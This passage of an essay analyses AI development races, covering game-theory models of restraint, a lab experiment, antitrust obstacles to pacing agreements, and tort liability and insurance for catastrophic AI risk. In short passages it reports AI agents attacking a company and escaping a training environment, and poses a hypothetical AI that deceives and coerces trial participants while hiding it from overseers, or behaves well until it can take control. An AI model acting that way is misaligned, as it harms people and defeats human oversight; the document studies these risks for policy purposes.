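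The argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If both developers wait, both get zero. So if the developer thinks there is a chance q that its waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, waiting is worth −50 × (1 − q). At a q of 10% this is −45, the same as deploying, and at any higher q waiting is the better choice. If the catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, a q of just over 1% is enough. So when the rival might wait in return, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a worse one makes waiting more attractive.

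Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the players decide before the race begins. In this model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The invented figures give the same result, since a developer that is sure its rival will wait gets 0 by waiting and −45 by deploying. Tan replies that in a race already under way, each side assumes the other is accelerating. That describes a fearful competitor well, but its fear is a belief about the rival that better information or a binding agreement could change.

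### When profit alone slows developers down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change speed at any moment and see the other's progress, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm goes beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, which risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for firms advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

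The outcome depends on the hazard that racing firms would face. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

| Hazard when both race | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
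| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than this gain, they would both rather race, even if they could agree not to. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When the hazard is larger than this loss, racing can't last, because either firm would gain by slowing down for a while on its own. When the hazard is between these two values, each firm wants to do what it expects the other to do.

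If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of that speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain in most cases, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

In the middle range, the threat of a renewed race deters each firm from speeding up, since each knows the other would follow. This works only if each firm notices when the other speeds up, and developers often have more advanced systems in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. If detection takes longer than a certain time, the firms can no longer sustain pacing in much of the middle range.

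Their result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found information about rivals dangerous, because teams in the older model choose their precautions only once. Those teams can use knowledge of a rival's position only to judge how close the race is. Firms that can respond to one another over months or years can also use it to enforce restraint. Frontier developers release AI systems repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the newer model fits them better, except perhaps for a final step that one of them could take in secret.

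Unilateral restraint does less good in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Gan's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a firm that falls back while its rival keeps racing doesn't reduce it. In Gan's model, each developer adds its own danger, so any developer that slows down reduces the total. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more plausible if the main danger is the first system that escapes control, while Gan's is more plausible if several developers could each cause a catastrophe independently.

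### Falling behind in the laboratory

The firms in these models calculate perfectly, which real people do not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 people recruited online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

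The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, and players who tied for the lead split them. But anyone who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 60%, each can expect about 27. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against an opponent who never does, wins the whole prize at little risk and can expect about 100. Each player therefore has a strong incentive to choose Unsafe, although both do badly if they keep doing so.

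Fernández Domingos and Han announced two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. A separate test of how willing players were to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

The other results come from a later search through the same data, covering 2,888 choices from the second round onward. The clearest is that players tended to imitate their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

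The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind were more likely to take risks. This result was barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

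Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people would have been safer without one. A setback also harmed only the player who had it, and a player who came second was safe, whereas a catastrophe that ended humanity would also kill the developers who lost the race. The experiment does suggest that people respond more to what a rival has just done than to the stated size of the risk. That matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where one firm's visible step could start a race or help slow one.

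### When competition could make AI safer

Competition makes many products safer. An airline that has crashes loses passengers to other airlines, so it has a commercial reason to maintain its planes. Gan leaves customers' reactions out of the developers' payoff, but his formula can be extended to include them. Let δ measure how much a month of extra care improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, in the same way that κ measures how much a month's delay harms them. The hurdle for a racing developer becomes

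Nr + (κ − δ)(N − 1)π.

With three developers and Gan's other figures, this falls to the common rule's 0.25% when δ is 8% a month. Customers would have to reward a month of care slightly more than the 7.5% that a month's head start earns in the market. Competition would then produce the coordinated pace without any rule.

Customers can reward care this much only if they can tell a careful developer from a careless one before a catastrophe. They must be able to see failures, trace them to the company responsible, and switch to a competitor. The failures they see must also have the same causes as the ones that could end humanity. A company might earn an excellent reputation by preventing data leaks and wrong answers while taking large risks that no customer sees in training its next model.

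Even well-informed customers might not punish careless developers. Choosing a safer airline makes a passenger safer, but buying from a more careful AI developer hardly protects a customer while the others carry on, so he has little reason to pay more or accept a weaker product. A large customer such as a government has more reason to insist on care because it can buy on behalf of millions of people. If it refused to buy from any developer responsible for a serious accident, that developer would lose part of the prize, which could also weaken Tan's argument that smaller disasters won't slow the race.

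Bostrom doubts that competition would protect people by producing many AI systems of similar strength that keep one another in check, as some hope. The systems might share the same flaw, especially if developers copy each other's methods, or they might interact in ways nobody expected. He also points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. A balance between AI systems could resemble a market in which they compete to serve people, but he thinks it might not last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them.

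## The argument that someone worse would do it otherwise

A company that believes AI could kill everyone can still defend building it on moral grounds, by arguing that competitors will build it anyway and would take less care.

Anthropic's founders started the company on this reasoning. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls the idea that a careful company could "reduce the overall risk from AI compared to what it would be" without that company. Rivals could adopt its published safety methods, its good practices would attract staff whom rivals also wanted, and its public analyses of risk would help society oversee the industry. He calls this a race to the top. He had written earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that refusing to build AI gives up its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control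 of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman make a related argument for having several developers, that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

The argument has three premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not this company builds it.
2. The catastrophe probability is lower with a careful company among the leaders than without one.
3. A company may take part in a dangerous activity if taking part lowers the total danger.

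On a stronger version of the third premise, the company has a duty to take part.

### Whether AI would arrive anyway

In January 2026, Amodei described humanity as entering a rite of passage that was "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, one company can make it arrive sooner. Amodei himself believes that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

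The first premise is most plausible when it concerns other countries. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and so would Chinese developers, whose models Amodei puts no more than six to twelve months behind in most cases. But a close follower can't necessarily take the lead. Saunders points out that a rival may have kept up by copying, and would then slow down if the leader did. If Chinese developers do rely on copying, every American advance also speeds them up. Saunders warns developers not to "race your own shadow", and wants anyone who invokes China to track facts such as how fast it is building data centres.

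People have misjudged such a race before. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, but later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Haggstrom criticises Amodei for insisting that pushing ahead is the only option, and suspects motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. Outsiders cannot check that suspicion, but a company that benefits so much from the first premise is a poor judge of whether it is true.

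### What one more developer does to the odds

The second premise is a claim about numbers, so an invented example can test it. Suppose four developers are competing, each is equally likely to build the decisive system, and any of them would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20%. A fifth developer joins with the same chance of winning, but its system would carry a risk of only 5%. The total is then

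0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%.

The newcomer has made everyone safer, provided that it stays careful and the others don't react.

| What happens | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| Four careless developers compete | 20% |
| A careful fifth joins and nobody else changes | 17% |
| It joins, and rivals copy its methods and cut their risk by a quarter | 13% |
| It joins, but pressure to keep up raises its own risk to 15% | 19% |
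| It joins, and the faster race raises all five developers' risk by a quarter | 21% |

The newcomer does more harm than good if its entry raises everyone's risk by more than about 18%. If its standards also slip, so that its own risk is 15%, an increase of little more than 5% is enough.

Amodei acknowledges that although the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "being ahead also accelerates the field". His evidence that rivals copy good practices comes from recruitment. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

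In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruitment method but suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His larger objection is that Anthropic leads others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the first does not make up for the second if even the best practices are far from adequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

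Anthropic has certainly sped up AI development. Amodei left OpenAI to found it as a more cautious alternative, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes it as winning the commercial race by September 2026. It is impossible to measure whether its example has done enough to make up for the added speed, because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic.

### Whether a careful company stays careful

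A company with a safer product still has to sell it. A magazine profile that Readwise reposted describes Anthropic in early 2025, days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as rushing to keep up with rivals' new models while closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. The profile adds that this was an awkward time to slow down, although Amodei had in effect promised to do so when he helped found the company.

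Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in a close race gains little from being the only one to promise to stop, so the change is understandable. But it also means the policy restricts Anthropic least when the race is closest, which is when developers have the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

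Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, and sometimes doesn't. The temptation to put revenue ahead of the mission is also growing. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market.

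### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers discussed the third premise long before AI companies relied on it. Bernard Williams gave an example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

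If only results count, George should take the job. Williams objected that this treats George only as a means of producing good or bad outcomes, when each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. On his view, George can refuse without being to blame for what the other man then does.

George would at least slow the weapons research by working half-heartedly. A frontier developer can't help in that way. It needs excellent models to influence the industry, so it can't contribute to safety without also adding to the danger.

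The people in danger also have a say. A contract killer can't defend himself by saying that his client had another killer waiting. The developer has a better defence, because it claims to make the victims safer. In the example, Daniel faces a 17% risk with the fifth developer and 20% without it, so he has reason to prefer five developers to four. He has even more reason to prefer that all five stop. Each developer can take the other four as given, but together the five create all of the danger, so the argument can excuse at most one careful company and can't justify what the industry does.

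A company that relies on this excuse should therefore try to end the situation that provides it. Saunders asks any developer in a race to write down in advance when it would stop, to compare the harm of a rival's victory with the danger of racing, and to seriously attempt to negotiate even if that seems unlikely to work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would get a bomb, and he resigned once it was clear that it would not.

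Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can do it, or how he would find out if he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every developer in the world. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If he would reject even a universal pause, he wants to build AI mainly for its benefits, and the threat of someone worse building it is only part of his case.

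### The most optimistic developer decides

Having several developers would create a problem even if all of them wanted only what was best for humanity. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several parties can take a step that affects everybody, whether anyone takes it depends on the party that judges it most favourably.

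Suppose five developers could each launch the same kind of system. As in the main example earlier, a launch benefits humanity on average only if p is below 7.7%. The true p is 10%. The developers' honest estimates are 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 15%, which average 10%. Four developers hold back, but the one that estimates 5% launches, and everyone bears the risk.

The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a bad launch, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

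1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

With ten developers, the chance of a bad launch is 89%. If the five had to decide by majority vote, their chance of a bad launch would fall to about 6%.

A lone optimist could correct for this by learning from the others. Suppose a launch was as likely to be good as bad before anyone studied it, and each of five developers judges correctly 80% of the time. The optimist should be 80% confident if it considers only its own judgement. But if it knows that the other four studied the question separately and said no, the chance that it is right falls to 1.5%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend deferring to the group in this way, through discussion, voting or giving weight to other people's restraint.

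If every developer has a veto, the same arithmetic makes a good launch less likely, since one mistaken pessimist can block it. Real developers' errors are less independent than those in the example, because the developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff. This reduces the effect of having more developers, but it doesn't help if they are all biased towards optimism because they all stand to profit.

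The cautious developers' fear of the optimist can do more damage than the optimist does. If they hurry to launch before a reckless rival, as in Tan's race, all five might go ahead even though four of them think nobody should.

### Restraint in 2026

During 2026, several developers slowed down or called for the whole industry to do so. In July, 1,134 employees of frontier developers backed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) mentions it among earlier appeals. OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on a next-generation model after its agents attacked another company in July.

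Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense, because the AI models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and because of the attack by OpenAI's agents. He proposed that every developer give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that developers in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the other two, which it couldn't take alone.

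*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. But Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A common rule would be unnecessary if every company could be relied on to delay its models over such concerns.

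Later in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment. The company says that it did so "at a real competitive cost" and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though no incident had forced it to, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also barred each new frontier model from helping to develop its successor for 14 days, and moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

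Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead. The delay therefore went further than the February policy seems to require of a company in a close race. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan. These releases show that Anthropic's delay did not lead Google to hold its models back, but they don't prove that Google was taking advantage of the delay, since it must have started work on the models earlier.

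On November 30, Amodei called on Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, and to let regulators block training or release. The same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. This difficulty is a serious weakness because restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends heavily on noticing when a rival speeds up.

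Congress had passed no new law by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The industry had only the voluntary White House Accord, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes as having no formal means of enforcement. Ya Libnan also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer release their most powerful internal models safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

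So developers can restrain themselves without a common rule, and two of them gave something up to do so. But the known pauses lasted weeks, and each company decided when to end its own. Anthropic's six-week pause was about a ninth as long as the shortest delay that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. He concluded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

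Critics see self-interest in these appeals. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, argues that big companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits but start-ups can't. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as a classic way to raise rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which answers part of Sacks's complaint, though a start-up that reached the frontier would still face the full cost. The critics may be right about the motive, but a limit that suits Anthropic could also lower p. Their point is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law or choose its own inspectors.

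### Why rivals can't simply agree

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including price-fixing and deals to limit output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output. If the court decided the deal did nothing else, even a compelling safety argument would probably not make the deal legal.

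In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society claimed that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who say that racing is dangerous are making much the same argument, although dangerous AI could threaten far more people than a dangerous bridge.

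Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between developers. In Gan's model, the shared rule that reduces the danger also maximises the developers' joint profit. Customers would have trouble telling whether an agreement was meant to prevent a catastrophe or to avoid expensive competition, and it could do both.

AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceX could take its part of the dispute to private arbitration. Public support for a slowdown is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but the suit gives cautious executives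 a reason to say less to one another.

Amodei suggested that the government could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. Sacks answered that the companies should "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel" (Townhall, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

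Officials are also sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head has offered to meet any developer that has a concrete concern.

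Kanter's point holds for much of what developers might want to do together. Under official guidance in place since 2014, sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust trouble, and developers could similarly share warnings about dangerous model behaviour. But companies can't solve the problems of development pace and release timing by sharing information, and according to Mondaq, the guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate on either.

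Antitrust law lets each developer slow down alone, but it is unclear whether it lets developers agree to slow down together. Slowing down together would achieve more, and each developer would lose less by it. A statute could avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same legal limit on the speed of development have not conspired with one another. But an American statute would not bind developers in China, and Amodei's case for taking part relies heavily on their presence.

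## Making developers pay for the risk they create

A state can let developers choose how fast to go and charge them for the harm they cause. A company that has to pay for every loss it imposes on others has a financial reason to take those losses as seriously as its own. Courts usually impose this charge through tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants legal liability to be the main way of governing AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he argues that developers understand their systems better than regulators do, so they can find cheaper ways to make them safe. Regulators are good at enforcing existing precautions, but a company that expects to pay for any harm also has a reason to look for new ones. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

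### A harm bigger than the company

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects a company's precautions under the two main rules of tort law. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care.

Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability when companies can't pay in full, as the earlier chemical plant example shows. The stronger tank costs $300,000 a year and halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of doing $1 billion of harm. Suppose the company is worth $400 million and a court would find it negligent for not having the tank. Under strict liability, the tank lowers the company's expected bill from $400,000 a year to $200,000. That saves less than the tank costs, so the company doesn't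 buy it. Under negligence, a company with the tank owes nothing, so the expected bill falls from $400,000 to zero and the company buys the tank.

Neither rule helps much when the harm is large enough. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a system with a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of harm, which is most of what the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the developer can expect to pay only $10 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would be worth $500 billion to society and $5 billion to the developer. A safeguard that instead limited the harm to $10 trillion would be worth $900 billion to society and nothing to the developer, since the disaster would still bankrupt it.

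If the harm is extinction, the expected payment falls from $10 billion to zero, because no court will sit.

A later paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), considers letting only companies with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity. This stops companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause from taking part too readily, but it also keeps out some whose work would be worth the risk. No company has $100 trillion, so a frontier developer could never meet an asset requirement large enough to cover the worst harms.

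### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. A court would add punitive damages to the sum that compensates the accident's victim.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying a system capable of such deception carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

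0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

The court adds this as punitive damages, so each victim receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. The company pays while it still has money, so it can't avoid paying by going bankrupt in a catastrophe.

A system may injure several groups of people, and some of the injuries say more about the larger danger than others. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

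S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss that courts can compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if a precaution that halves the injury also halves the catastrophic risk. E_A is the average of E_P over all the injuries.

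Suppose total punitive damages, N, are $2 billion and two groups each lose $5 million. Deception injured the first group, with an E_P of 1, and an ordinary software fault injured the second, with an E_P of 0.2. The average E_P is 0.6, so the first group receives about $1.67 billion in punitive damages and the second about $330 million. Damages are weighted this way because a company could otherwise save money by preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger.

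The award also has to reflect how likely the smaller accident was. If the clinical trial had a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, a $2 billion award costs the company $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. For the company to expect to pay the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion. Weil's formula gives this figure if C_T is the loss the company could have expected beforehand, here $1 million. But he also suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system actually did, which brings the award back to $2 billion and charges the company too little.

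### Too few warnings, or too large a risk

Weil accepts that his plan fails if smaller accidents are rare. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he calculates that if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the most a company and its insurers could pay, but if there are ten, they can cover only ten times that amount.

A developer that could pay at most $1 trillion would therefore need to face 100 warning cases for each $100 trillion catastrophe. Extinction, valued at $12,000 trillion in the main example, would require 12,000 cases. The most worrying kind of AI might produce hardly any warning cases, because a system that understood its situation could behave well until it was able to take control.

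The award can also be too big to pay. Weil imagines a system with a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. With the same value for humanity, the award would be $12 billion, which a large developer could afford. If the chance were 1%, the award would be $120 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion can pay the full price of an extinction risk only up to about 1 in 12,000, even if a warning case is certain to occur. Above that level, the threat of bankruptcy might still make the developer careful, but it would have no financial reason to prefer a 0.1% risk to a 10% one.

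### What a court would have to decide

Under present American law, a victim's first difficulty is proving negligence. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the victim must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that courts don't count not building the system as a precaution. He compares this to a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip.

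He therefore wants courts to apply strict liability, as they already do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. This conflicts with Shavell's finding that negligence works better against companies that can't pay. But to apply a negligence rule well, a court must know what adequate care would have been, and no one knows that for frontier AI. Strict liability avoids that question, and the punitive damages are meant to deal with the company's inability to pay.

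The victim must still show that the system caused the harm. Weil expects that many AI harms can be traced to a particular system, whereas climate damage can't be traced to a particular ton of carbon dioxide, but he concedes that some AI harms can't be traced either. If one developer publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and a rival then rushes to release a dangerous system that causes a disaster, nobody could successfully sue the first developer, even though it made the disaster more likely. Most of the damage from racing happens in this indirect way.

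Punitive damages also face legal limits. Courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct and are reluctant to let them far exceed the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the loss. Weil replies that courts could drop the requirement of malice, since the purpose of the damages is to deter, and that legislation is the more likely route. A statute could change the rule about conduct, but it couldn't override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

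The hardest task would be estimating N. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. Tests would then estimate whether the system could cause one in each of these ways, and whether it would. The court would judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company made its decision.

Critics doubt that juries can estimate the danger well. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects their estimates to be improvised and vary widely, and he thinks some companies would consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, even if it is unstated, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. He is right about that, but a regulator can revise a poor estimate the following year, while a jury award that is wrong by a factor of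 100 could bankrupt a careful company or barely affect a reckless one.

Many cases would never reach a jury. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the great majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set no precedent. He adds that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for vaccine makers, doctors, day-care centres and towns.

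### Insurance before the accident

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. The premium would cost the developer money immediately, even if its managers were sure nothing would go wrong.

Shavell found that compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take, and less careful if it can't. An insurer that could not tell whether the chemical plant had the stronger tank would charge the same premium either way. The company would then have no reason to buy the tank, and less to lose from an accident than if it were uninsured.

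*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall. Some have inspected their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or taught customers to comply superficially and hide information. For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably owned by the developers it insures. He would not let a developer meet an insurance requirement through an insurance company that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

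Ordinary insurers were becoming more wary of AI by 2026. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Specialist firms insure against failures by AI systems, but only for losses far smaller than those a catastrophe would cause.

Trout treats extinction as uninsurable and estimates that insurers could cover about $20 billion of catastrophic AI risk. That is 2% of the value of a $1 trillion developer, so insurance would add little to what such a company could pay. It would mainly help by bringing in an outsider who loses money if the developer is careless.

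### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 until the end of 2065, the money for victims now comes in layers:

- The operator of a large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance for the site.
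- If an accident costs more than that, operators across the country contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they own, in yearly instalments.
- Once these payments reach their limit, at about $16 billion in total, the operators owe nothing more. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but not to pay any particular sum.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay for insurance against the largest accidents. Its value depends on how likely those accidents are. If a reactor has a 1 in a million chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage beyond the cap, the subsidy for that reactor is worth $100,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $10 million a year.

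Supporters of the cap can answer that victims receive more from the common fund than they would from one bankrupt operator. Even without the cap, a company worth $10 billion could pay no more than that plus its insurance. This is a reasonable defence of the fund, but it doesn't justify the cap when an operator or its parent company could afford to pay more than the cap requires.

Weil thinks the Act is a poor model for AI. He argues that it makes sense as a way to compensate victims, but that the developer of a dangerous system should face as much of the largest loss as possible. He adds that nuclear safety does not depend on the threat of damages because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas no regulator could write rules that would make advanced AI safe.

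The second layer is more useful for AI than the cap. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, an article in Lawfare, proposes that when one developer can't pay for a catastrophe it caused, the others should cover the rest. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals and to share safety methods with them. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could pay for a much larger disaster than one could. But $5 trillion is 5% of the $100 trillion harm, and the money would be no use after extinction.

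### A fee on each training run

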